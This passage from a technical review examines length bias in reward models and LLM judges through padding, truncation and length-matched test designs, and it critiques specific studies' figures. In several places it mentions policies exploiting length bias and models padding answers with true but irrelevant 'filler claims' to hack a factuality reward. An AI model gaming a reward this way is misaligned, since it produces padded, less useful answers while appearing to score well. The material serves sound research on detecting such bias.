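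Bharadwaj and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to reduce the bias by training the reward models further on 1,000 new pairs in which the rejected response had been made longer. The skew rate for length fell by 15.2 points (95% interval 0.7 to 29.7). The miscalibration rate fell by only 3.4 points, with an interval from a drop of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together brought the length skew down to 45.2%, closer to the human 33.7%, and reduced miscalibration by 3.6 points. The models became less likely to choose long answers overall, but there was no clear evidence that they had learned which long answers people disliked.

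Noise in the human votes limits how low miscalibration could go. The agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it can't fall below 66.7%. For length it was 71.9%, the lowest of the five features, which works out to 14 unanimous pairs out of 89, or 16%. Three people voting at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. Overall, the majority votes still clearly favor the shorter version, but the vote on any single pair is weak evidence about which version is better, so even an excellent reward model would disagree with many of the majority votes.

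### Why the baseline is not 50%

People preferred the shorter version in about two thirds of these pairs. A reward model with a skew rate of 50% would prefer the longer version half the time, which is more often than people did. That rate would be a reasonable standard for an unbiased model if the two versions were equally good, since small differences in wording would then decide each comparison more or less at random.

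The reward models' figure of 60.1% has a rough interval of 50% to 70%, so it is barely distinguishable from the 50% that would indicate no preference. The gap between it and the human figure of 33.7% is much harder to attribute to chance.

The human baseline also makes the comparison less vulnerable to some of RATE's problems. Bharadwaj and colleagues always lengthened first and shortened second, so any damage from the second pass fell on the shorter version. If that made an answer worse, the people judging the pair could take the damage into account, because they read the same two texts that the reward model scored. The result is less specific, however, since a disagreement between the model and the human majority may come from a difference other than length.

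Human preferences can contain length biases, as the earlier sections showed, and a reward model with the same biases would pass this test. The baseline also depends on who votes and what they want from an answer. Where correctness defines quality, an external standard is better. Fein and colleagues used one for their verbose mathematics answers and found biases in both directions.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with an additional signal, which measured how well a second model could reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. They lengthened chosen responses, shortened them again, and compared the rewards for the two versions. On helpfulness prompts, an ordinary reward model had an accuracy of 24.6% and the modified one 48.0%. If accuracy is the share of pairs in which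 the shortened version gets the higher reward, as the comparison implies, the ordinary model gave the longer version the higher reward about 75% of the time and the modified model 52%.

Lu and colleagues accurately describe the modified model's choices as indifferent to length, but they did not ask people to judge the rewrites. If people disliked the longer versions as often as they did in the Chatbot Arena pairs, the target for choosing the shorter version would be about 66%, and 48.0% would still reflect too much preference for length. If the longer versions were better, the target would be lower.

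Lu and colleagues also checked that the modified model had not simply become less responsive to everything. They compared the lengthened answer with a lengthened version that drifted off topic. The ordinary model preferred the on-topic answer 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, and the modified model preferred it 64.2% of the time.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Reber and colleagues found that length effects shrink when rewrites replace naive comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues found, with the same kind of rewrites, that reward models favor length too much. These results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. RATE averages the reward differences, while the skew rate is the share of pairs in which the longer version scores higher. If the longer version gains 0.10 points in six pairs out of ten and loses 0.15 in the other four, the average effect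 is zero and the skew rate is 60%.

A skew of 60.1% can also come from a small average effect. If the reward differences followed a normal distribution, that rate would correspond to a mean about 0.26 standard deviations above zero. The human rate of 33.7% would correspond to −0.42 on the same scale. Most of the gap between models and people would then come from people's dislike of the longer versions, which is missed when the models' mean is compared only with zero.

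The studies also used different reward models and text. Reber and colleagues rewrote existing material, including forum answers and film reviews, and their examples contain abbreviations, typos and rambling. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with polished answers from GPT-4o. Lengthening a terse forum reply might make it clearer, while lengthening an already complete answer is more likely to add padding. People might have preferred the longer version more often if they had judged the forum replies.

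The stronger suggestion, that length bias is mainly an artifact, is harder to reconcile with the human judgements. Naive evaluation can exaggerate the effect of length on the reward, but a reward model can still favor length more than the quality of the answers justifies. Testing the suggestion properly would require human judgements of the pairs on which FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM showed small effects.

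## Padding and truncating answers

Padding adds words to an answer without adding relevant content, so it changes less than a general request to make the answer longer would. Any change in reward must come from the extra words or from how they read. Truncation shortens an answer by cutting text off, which also damages the answer.

### From repeated sentences to wordier steps

The crudest way to pad an answer is to repeat text it already contains. This adds no new claims or calculations, so it can't introduce a mistake. But repetition is a fault in itself, so a reward model that gives a lower score when every sentence appears twice may be responding to the repetition rather than the length. A higher score is better evidence that the model favors length, since repeating sentences rarely improves an answer.

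Stock filler is less conspicuous. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in language models that judge answers, pairs the claim "3.11 > 3.8" with a longer version that begins "As we all know, in mathematics". Both versions are wrong because 3.8 is larger, but the test works as long as they are equally wrong. The filler doesn't change the claim but makes it sound more certain, so a judge might prefer the longer version for its certainty rather than its length.

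Other tests use a language model to write the padding. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) prompts the model for sentences that are "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant" and instructs it not to add new information or change the style.

The subtlest edits reword each step. In an example from *Reward Under Attack* (2026), the instruction to divide both sides by 4 becomes a passage that states the goal, repeats the equation and describes the division before reaching the same result, x = 3. The mathematics stays the same, but almost all the wording changes. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that such expansions may alter a response's fluency, style or perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model) even when they add no information. Subtler edits therefore change more of the answer than cruder ones do, but the result looks more like the verbose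 text that a policy might write.

Adding several kinds of padding in equal amounts can separate the effect of length from the effect of a particular kind of padding. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) did this with irrelevant text, repeats of points already in the response, and new relevant material from other responses to the same prompt. It tested a score based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of text as numbers, rather than a reward model. The score barely changed with irrelevant or repeated text and rose much more with new relevant material. A score driven by length would have risen about equally in all three cases. The same comparison would also work for reward models.

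Irrelevant text can also be true, which is a problem for rewards that check facts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls true but irrelevant statements "filler claims" and warns that a model can use them to hack a factuality reward. It plots the reward for a biography against the number of filler claims in it, for a version of the reward with a relevance term and an earlier version without one.

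### The repeated-list test and its successors

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early padding test on language models used as judges. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the new list before the original. An answer with five items then had ten, with every point made twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

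Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures were not random choices between answers the judges considered equal. GPT-4 did well even though it had written the padding itself, so a preference for its own wording probably does not explain its good result. The test could detect only a bias toward long answers, because a judge that always preferred the shorter answer would have received a perfect score.

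In a newer test, Soumik (2026, *Judging the Judges*) had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a judge that always declares a tie scores 0. Soumik also cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length and counted how often each judge preferred the complete version.

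| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt | Preferred complete over cut version, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

Soumik concludes that the direction of the bias varies between model families. The strong preference for longer answers in Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak, because with 50 pairs the 95% interval can extend about 0.28 on either side of the score. Claude's score also became slightly positive when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis.

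The pairs are also flawed. In 16 of the 50, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in almost a third of the test, preferring the longer answer meant preferring the unedited one.

### Padded correct answers against wrong ones

Fein and colleagues compared padded correct answers with wrong ones, so that a length bias would show up as a wrong ranking. Their problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem 100 times. The researchers checked the answers and sampled one correct and one incorrect response. The same model then rewrote the correct response with more explanation and context, making it at least two to three times longer while keeping the answer. Each problem had three responses:

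- C, a concise correct answer, 171 words on average;
- I, an incorrect answer, 184 words on average;
- V, a verbose correct answer, 477 words on average.

Five reward models scored all three. The measure is the change in accuracy when the verbose answer replaces the concise one:

change = share of problems with r(V) > r(I) − share of problems with r(C) > r(I).

If length makes no difference to the ranking, the change is zero.

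| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length. It scored 83.7% when the correct answers were verbose because it favors long text, and it would probably score very low if the incorrect answers were padded instead.

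The four newer models lost accuracy. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell to 56.2%, not far above chance. On at least a quarter of the problems, it scored the concise correct answer above the wrong answer but the verbose correct answer below it.

Fein and colleagues describe this as overcorrection, in which data curation meant to remove a preference for verbose responses may have created the opposite preference. That is plausible, but the experiment compares finished models that differ in many ways, not one model trained with and without the curation. The models may also have learned that long solutions to easy problems are often wrong. In this sample, incorrect answers were on average 13 words longer than the concise correct ones.

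Correctness is a valid standard here only if the verbose answers are still correct. The researchers checked the answers before a small model rewrote them, and a small model can make mistakes when it expands a solution to almost three times its length. A reward model that detected a new mistake would be right to lower the score. Occasional mistakes could explain much of the 7.5-point fall for Skywork-Llama-8B, but they are less likely to explain a fall of 25 points.

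Only the correct answer was rewritten, so the change in accuracy also includes any effect of the rewriter's style. Rewriting the verbose answer back to its original length, as RATE does, would help remove that effect. Testing a verbose incorrect answer would show whether the penalty applies equally to right and wrong solutions.

The change in accuracy also doesn't measure how much padding lowers the reward. Suppose the toy reward has a length penalty, 2q − kn, where n now counts words, and the responses to every problem have the average lengths. The verbose answer is 293 words longer than the wrong one, so it gets a lower reward once k exceeds 2 / 293, or about 0.0068. Raising k from 0.006 to 0.007 increases the reduction in the correct answer's reward from 1.8 to 2.1 points, but accuracy drops from 100% to zero. AllenAI-Llama-8B may therefore have a stronger length penalty than Skywork-Llama-8B,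 or a smaller gap between its rewards for correct and incorrect answers. Reporting the average of r(V) − r(C) beside the average of r(C) − r(I) would help to separate these explanations.

### Opposite signs from the same reward model

Skywork-Llama-8B gives verbose answers lower rewards on GSM8K, but on RewardBench 2 its rewards correlate positively with length (0.267). The contrast is sharper for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which has a higher correlation and the largest loss of accuracy.

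The most likely explanation is the kind of reversal seen earlier in the twenty invented responses. Longer responses on RewardBench 2 may be better, or may belong to prompts that receive higher rewards in general, whereas each pair of concise and verbose GSM8K answers shares the same problem, reasoning and result.

Other figures from Fein and colleagues support this explanation. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation was 0.134 among responses to the same open-ended AlpacaEval prompt and only 0.022 among attempts at the same GSM8K problem. The correlation shrinks as the comparison becomes more like the padding test. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the benchmark correlation is Spearman's and the other two are Pearson's, and the responses come from different sources.

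Even on GSM8K, the correlation is near zero rather than clearly negative, so comparing answers to the same problem does not fully explain the reversal. The unfinished short attempts mentioned earlier could offset a penalty on extra words. The padded answers are also much longer than the originals, and the reward might rise with length up to a few hundred words and then fall.

Padding the RewardBench 2 responses by several amounts would test these explanations. If the rewards fell, the positive correlation would have to come from quality or from differences between prompts. If the rewards rose, the penalty on GSM8K would be specific to mathematics or to unusually long solutions.

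### Padding the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of giving the whole response one score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested whether longer steps receive higher scores. The models they describe read the problem and the steps so far, then compare a "correct" token with an "incorrect" one:

score = e^(l₊) / (e^(l₊) + e^(l₋)),

where l₊ and l₋ are the model's raw outputs for the two tokens. The result lies between 0 and 1.

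The researchers lengthened steps either by writing each one twice or by having DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, reword it at slightly greater length. They instructed DeepSeek to keep the number of steps the same and to leave any mistakes uncorrected, so the padding applied to right and wrong reasoning alike. In a manual check of 300 reworded pairs, 95.3% preserved the original meaning. The longer versions consistently received higher scores.

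The newer models did the opposite with verbose GSM8K answers. Both tests use mathematics, so a general bias against long mathematical solutions can't explain the earlier penalty. In this test, DeepSeek expanded the steps only slightly, whereas the verbose GSM8K answers were 2.8 times as long as the concise ones. The process reward models were also trained on labels that mark individual steps as correct or incorrect, not on preferences between whole responses.

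Zheng, Zhu and colleagues give a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, so raising one step's score doesn't always raise the solution's. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, raising either of the first two scores by padding leaves the solution at 0.4, but padding the third step until it scores 0.6 raises the solution to 0.6.

In a test of how this affects selection, the reward model chose from 16 solutions per problem, eight originals and eight lengthened versions. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, the uncorrected model's selections had an average length of 556 and were 44.8% accurate. After a correction that combined a length penalty with a learned estimate of the bias, the average length was 313 and accuracy was 49.2%. The shorter selections are partly a product of the design, because half of the candidates were lengthened. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that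 length had been distorting the choice, although the correction also involved retraining the reward model, which may have improved it in other ways. With only the correction added to the original reward model, accuracy was 48.0%.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tests process reward models with three edits that change the structure of the reasoning but preserve the final answer: inflating the steps, reordering them and adding expressions of confidence. Step inflation affected Qwen2.5-Math-PRM most, with an inflation rate of 47.6% (± 4.3 points). The researchers measure score inflation separately from loss of sensitivity to correctness. The distinction matters because a model could add the same amount to every padded solution's score and still rank correct solutions above incorrect ones.

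*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that scoring steps makes length easier to exploit. It reports that length has a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens at the step level and 50.6 at the solution level. Greater variation may give a policy more room to exploit a length bias, but it is not evidence that the bias exists. The padded steps are stronger evidence because the score changes when the length does.

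### What a truncated answer has lost

Truncating an answer shortens it, removes some of its content, and may leave it visibly unfinished. Any of these changes could lower the reward, so truncation is not simply the reverse of padding.

The Soumik study truncated 25 answers between sentences, which made the endings less abrupt. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, and Soumik takes this as evidence that they can recognize completeness. That is reasonable for Claude and GPT-4o, which had little preference for padded answers under the same prompt. But Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also favored the padded answers, so a preference for length could explain their choices in both tests.

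A summary that is as short as the cut version but covers the whole answer would help to separate the causes. The fall in reward then splits into two parts:

r(full) − r(cut) = [r(full) − r(summary)] + [r(summary) − r(cut)].

The cut version and the summary have the same length, so any difference in their scores must come from the missing content or the unfinished ending. The full answer and the summary are both complete, so the difference in their scores comes from length and detail. Adding a closing sentence to the cut version, and trimming it elsewhere to keep the length equal, would separate the effect of the unfinished ending from that of the missing content.

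Suppose a reward model gives an answer up to 3 points, in proportion to how much of the essential content the answer covers. It also adds 0.005 points per token and subtracts 1 point for an unfinished ending.

| Version | Tokens | Essential content | Finished | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 400 | 100% | yes | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Complete summary | 160 | 100% | yes | 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 |
| Cut, with a closing sentence | 160 | 40% | yes | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 |
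| Cut | 160 | 40% | no | 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1 |

Truncation lowers the reward by 4 points, of which 1.2 come from length, 1.8 from missing content and 1 from the unfinished ending. Comparing only the full and truncated answers would overstate the effect of length more than threefold.

A real reward model might give some of the 1.2 points for detail that the summary omitted. Padding the summary back to 400 tokens would show how much of the difference comes from length alone. For mathematics, the summary could be a solution that keeps every necessary step but uses fewer words. *Reward Under Attack* includes an edit of this kind, which shortens the wording of a step but keeps its formula.

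### Reward models and half-finished reasoning

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the first half of the steps in mathematical solutions, the second half, or everything except the final answer. The reward models they tested estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Removing all the steps changed the reward most, and removing the second half often changed it more than removing the first half. These changes are absolute differences, |r − r*|, between the original reward r and the reward after truncation r*, so they do not show whether the shorter versions scored lower.

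Their best-of-N results are easier to interpret. The reward model scored only truncated solutions, and the researchers checked whether the solution it selected was correct. The figures below are accuracies averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. The outcome model scores each solution as a whole, and the two process models use the score of the last step.

| Reward model and number of candidates | No selection | Full solutions | First half removed | Second half removed |
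|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| Llama outcome model, 8B, N = 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama process model, 8B, N = 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 30.8% | 29.7% |

For the Skywork model, removing the second half of each solution eliminated almost all of the benefit of selection, although that benefit had been only 2.1 points. The Llama models kept well over half of their benefit, even though the removed steps normally include the final answer. They could apparently predict from the early steps which solutions would succeed.

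Every candidate lost half of its steps, so a fixed penalty for unfinished solutions would not have changed the ranking. Accuracy therefore probably fell mainly because the missing steps contained information about which solution was right. Xu and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that reward models depend on complete reasoning. The results provide little evidence about length bias, because the test did not include complete solutions of the same reduced length.

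Scoring an answer after each word is a finer version of the same test, since each partial answer is a truncated one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) did this with the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and a reward model designed to give coherent scores to partial answers. For "It is Rome", the score fell during the opening words and rose sharply at "Rome". The paper interprets the fall as a preference for direct answers, but the capital had not yet appeared, so missing content could also explain it. The final rewards are better evidence of such a preference, because "Rome" alone scored higher than both "It is Rome" and a version that correctly added the city's nickname. However, this is a single question whose complete answer is one word long.

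## Pairs matched in length but different in quality

When a good answer and a bad one have the same length, a reward model can't use length to choose between them. The share of such pairs in which the model gives the good answer the higher reward measures discrimination, the ability to tell good answers from bad. This measure can expose a weakness that longer answers hide, as it did for DeBERTa on grade-school mathematics.

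A perfect score on matched pairs does not rule out a length bias, as the toy reward showed. If each token were worth a full point instead of a hundredth, a correct answer would lose to any wrong answer three tokens longer. Accuracy on matched pairs would still be 100%, because the length term cancels in every pair.

The design therefore needs a companion test that varies length. Matched pairs measure how many points a reward model gives for correctness, and padding a response measures how much each added token changes the score. Dividing the first figure by the second estimates the break-even gap, which is the number of extra tokens that would offset an error. For a real reward model this estimate is only rough, since the effect of a token may change with length.

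### Selecting pairs that already match

The easiest way to get matched pairs is to search an existing dataset for answers whose lengths differ by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, the shorter answer must be at least 90% as long as the longer one, so a 300-token answer can be paired with one of 270 tokens but not one of 260. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, sorted by what is wrong with the worse answer.

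| Flaw in the worse answer | Pairs | Pairs within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact or calculation | 300 | 90 |
| Missing part | 400 | 20 |
| Rambling | 300 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 |

The filter discards 875 pairs and removes some types of flaw more than others. Answers with a missing part are usually shorter, and rambling answers are usually longer, so most pairs with these flaws differ in length by more than the tolerance allows. As a result, pairs with wrong facts rise from 30% of the original set to 72% of the matched set.

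This changes the score even if the reward model has no length bias. If it ranks 90% of the wrong-fact pairs correctly and 60% of the others, its accuracy is 69% on the full dataset and about 82% on the matched pairs. The smaller sample also widens the 95% interval from about ±3 points to about ±7. The 82% mainly reflects how well the model detects factual errors and provides little evidence about how it handles incomplete or rambling answers.

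A percentage tolerance also permits large gaps between long answers. A 10% tolerance allows an answer of 2,500 tokens to be paired with one of 2,250, and that 250-token gap is enough to make the toy model prefer the wrong answer. Checking only the average lengths is weaker still, because the averages can be close even when individual pairs differ widely in both directions. In *PIKA*, the chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969. That 7.5% difference would pass a 10% tolerance even if many of the individual pairs did not.

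*SERL* (2025) trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers, using a length filter to keep only comparisons between answers of similar length. How well this filter removes the influence of length depends on how strongly the remaining differences in length affect the judge's choices.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained reward models on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of human-ranked conversations, and grouped the test pairs by length gap. Their percentages imply that about 186 of the 368 pairs had answers within 50 words or tokens of each other, so matching lengths even this loosely would discard about half the test pairs.

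| Reward model built on | Accuracy, better answer shorter by up to 50 | Accuracy, better answer longer by up to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 39.0% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.9% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 67.9% |

If small length gaps had no influence, the two columns should be about equal, unless one group of pairs is harder for other reasons. The smallest model preferred the longer answer in about three quarters of the pairs within the window. Its combined accuracy of about 66% on these pairs looks like modest discrimination and hides this preference. Anyone who uses a tolerance should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer is slightly shorter and pairs where it is slightly longer.

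### Writing answers to a target length

A researcher can avoid discarding pairs by having a language model write answers of the required length. Models rarely match a word count exactly, so this usually takes several attempts. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing the quality of written work, used this method to make longer outputs to compare with its excellent ones. The researchers requested a length within 2% of a target and accepted the first complete output that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one. They warn that regenerating and selecting outputs may change quality as well as length.

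Matching length can widen or narrow the quality gap between two responses. A model asked for 300 words on a question that needs 80 will probably pad its answer, while a model asked to cut a 600-word explanation to 300 may leave out a necessary step. If the target length suits the good answer better than the bad one, the gap grows and the test becomes easier for reasons unrelated to the reward model. Sampling repeatedly until a response fits the target adds another selection effect, because the accepted response may be unusual for the model that wrote it.

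Hu and colleagues matched length using wide bands instead of a narrow target. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with GPT-4 reference answers that average 363 words. The researchers had GPT-4 write additional references in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each answer with the reference from its band. They asked people and a GPT-4 judge to compare three kinds of GPT-4 answer with both the original and the length-matched references. One kind, the "enhanced" answers, came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

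| Answers under test | Human win rate, ordinary reference | GPT-4 win rate, ordinary reference | Human win rate, same-band reference | GPT-4 win rate, same-band reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With same-band references, the average difference between GPT-4 and the human judges fell from about 4 points to about 1, which is good evidence that length had caused part of their disagreement. The larger shifts in the win rates may not all have been corrections of bias, because people's preferences also changed, and a shorter reference may be a worse answer that a concise response can beat more easily.

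Concise answers still won less than 30% of comparisons within their band, even though GPT-4 wrote both answers. Differences in length may explain some of this, because the 0–200 word band can pair a 40-word answer with a 190-word one. The bands also separate answers of nearly equal length, such as 199 and 201 words.

Hu and colleagues also compared their method with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate the result at equal length. This win rate differs by 2 to 10 points from human judgements made with same-band references. Hu and colleagues criticise it for a larger difference, 7 to 24 points, but they measured that against human judgements made with the ordinary references, whose length the regression is supposed to adjust for. The regression is less accurate than matching in this test, but by much less than their comparison suggests.

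Matching also reduced the measured benefit of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but most of the benefit remained. DPO lengthened the answers of three TÜLU 2 models from roughly 180–200 words to 270–280. It raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the ordinary references, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references in the same length band.

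### Equal length, unequal information

Two responses with the same number of tokens can contain different amounts of information. Hu and colleagues measured information by conditional entropy, which rises with word count, so length is a reasonable proxy across a large collection, but it can be a very poor one for a particular pair. For example, one of their answers made by pasting the same text three times would normally contain much less information than a newly written answer of the same length.

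Two answers of the same length can contain different amounts of information, and whether this spoils the test depends on what the test is for. Suppose two answers have 200 tokens each, but one gives eight relevant facts while the other gives four and fills the rest with pleasantries. A reward model that scores the first higher has detected a real difference in quality. But if the researcher wants to know whether the model can detect false statements, the extra facts are a confounder, and the two answers should contain about the same amount of information.

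Hu and colleagues tried this second kind of matching. They prompted GPT-4 for biased, inconsistent, illogical, verbose and toxic answers while keeping the average entropy close to that of ordinary answers. All five kinds won far fewer than half of their comparisons, while answers written to be relevant or logical won more than half. This supports their claim that quality depends on more than the amount of information. But entropy does not measure whether information is useful, so similar averages don't guarantee that the two answers in each pair were equally informative to a reader.

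The same distinction affects Hu and colleagues' results for actual reward models. All ten they tested gave detailed answers the highest average reward and concise answers the lowest. They present this as length bias, but the detailed answers also contained more information, which their account treats as part of quality. We would expect the same ranking from a model that rewards useful detail as from one that rewards length.

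### Planting an error

Editing a good answer to introduce an error gives the closest match in length. Changing one digit in a solution or one date in a biography makes the answer wrong but leaves almost all of the wording unchanged. RM-Bench similarly compares correct and incorrect answers written in the same style.

A planted error may be easier to detect than a natural one. If a solution correctly calculates 7 + 5 and the edit changes only its last line from 12 to 13, the answer contradicts the working above it. A reward model could detect that inconsistency without being able to solve the problem, whereas a natural wrong answer often follows consistently from an earlier mistake. But a single changed digit in a long response may barely affect the reward, even in a model that handles larger mistakes well. A harmless edit of the same size, such as replacing a word with a synonym, would show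 how much the reward changes just from altering the text.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, produced pairs of this kind on a large scale. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the chosen response was longer, then had GPT-4o-mini make two kinds of variant:

- about 474,000 with the same meaning and a different length, made by adding or removing filler, repetition and redundant phrases, by paraphrasing, or by changing the format;
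- about 471,000 with a different meaning and a similar length, made by removing details, substituting facts, elaborating, or turning figurative language into literal statements.

In one example of substitution, a singer's fourth album becomes his fifth, and a career that began in the 1970s begins in the 1980s.

Two responses counted as similar in length if they fell in the same one of five token ranges, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. Answers of 100 and 200 tokens therefore matched, even though that difference is worth 1 point in the toy reward, half as much as correctness. The top range, from 377 to 5,220 tokens, is wide enough for length to outweigh correctness, although few responses were that long.

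To check the edits' effect on meaning, the researchers trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of pair and discarded the pairs it misclassified. About 99% passed. This is weak evidence that the edits worked, because the classifier's training labels recorded which kind of edit GPT-4o-mini had been told to make. If GPT-4o-mini regularly changed the meaning when told to preserve it, the classifier would have learned to accept those changes.

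The quality labels are also doubtful for some edits. Kim and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer each original over its length-matched variant, assuming the variant was worse. A false date makes an answer worse, but elaboration might improve it. In their example, the elaborated version names two of the singer's hit songs. Since the original is always the preferred response in these pairs, a reward model could also learn to penalize GPT-4o-mini's style.

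### Accuracy before and after training

Kim and colleagues chose their training data by checking whether matching the lengths of two answers reversed their ranking. They scored each pair, then scored it again with one answer replaced by variants that kept its meaning but were about as long as the other answer. They classified a pair as length-biased if more than half of the variants reversed the ranking, which happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%). Some reversals may have come from the new wording, because the study did not include a control that rewrote answers without changing their length.

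They then trained reward models on about 412,000 pairs, combining the variants that had reversed a ranking with the matching sets of equal-length pairs. The table shows one model, built on OpenLLaMA-3B, before and after full training. The last row uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, but only for pairs in which people preferred an answer at least two length ranges shorter than the other. Kim and colleagues call accuracy on these pairs "length-controlled accuracy", although the two answers in each pair differ greatly in length.

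| Test | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 50% | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 50% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench: safety | 50% | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 50% | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| RewardBench 2: factuality | 25% | 36.4% | 46.1% |
| RewardBench 2: precise instructions | 25% | 27.5% | 19.7% |
| RewardBench 2: mathematics | 25% | 35.0% | 24.4% |
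| RewardBench 2: safety | 25% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| RewardBench 2: focus | 25% | 23.8% | 19.9% |
| Chatbot Arena: shorter answer preferred | 50% | 24.9% | 49.3% |

Retraining greatly reduced the model's preference for length: the original chose the longer answer in about 75% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, and the retrained model did so in about 51%. This is not evidence of better judgement, because choosing at random would give about the same result. Accuracy in all four RewardBench categories also moved to within 3 points of chance. The simplest explanation is that the original model relied heavily on length, and retraining removed that reliance without teaching the model a better way to judge answers. Relying on length would have helped in chat and hurt in safety, where a short refusal is often correct.

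The exception is Factuality, where accuracy rose by almost 10 points to well above chance and was similar in all three training runs. The equal-length pairs with substituted facts may have taught the model something about factual errors. Kim and colleagues report that the average score on RewardBench 2 rose from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the original scores in the five categories average 29.3%, not 25.0%, which would make the change a slight fall.

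Their claim that the training reduced length bias without harming general performance is only partly convincing, because the model had little general performance to lose. None of these benchmarks matches answers in length, so they also can't directly show whether the model became better at judging answers of equal length. Held-out pairs of equal length with human quality labels would test this.

### Balancing length instead of matching it

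Cai and colleagues built a test set in which the answers differ in length but length gives no advantage. In their original OpenAssistant test set, always choosing the longer answer would pick the better one in 59.8% of pairs. GPT-4o rewrote each pair twice, once with the worse answer longer and once with it shorter. A program checked the lengths, and a separate prompt checked that each rewrite kept its meaning. On the resulting "quality" set, choosing by length alone scores exactly 50%.

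Twenty volunteers each judged ten pairs, ignoring length and format, and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. This supports the labels, though some of the disagreement may have arisen because rewriting changed an answer's quality.

Ordinary reward models built on six versions of Qwen and Llama scored between 54.3% and 60.8%. These low scores could come from difficulty telling better answers from worse ones or from a strong length bias, and balancing the set doesn't show which. Reporting scores separately for the half where the worse answer is shorter and the half where it is longer would help, because a model biased toward longer answers would do much better on the first half.

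Another of their tests suggests that weak discrimination was part of the problem. They replaced each prompt with an empty one or with a prompt from a different conversation. The reward models still preferred the same answer in at least 85% of pairs, and their accuracy barely changed: one model scored 63.9% with the correct prompt and 64.4% with a random one. This shows directly that the models largely ignored the prompt. Cai and colleagues also take it as evidence of length bias, but the models could have relied on fluency or formatting as well as length. The same substitution would be a useful check on any set of matched pairs.

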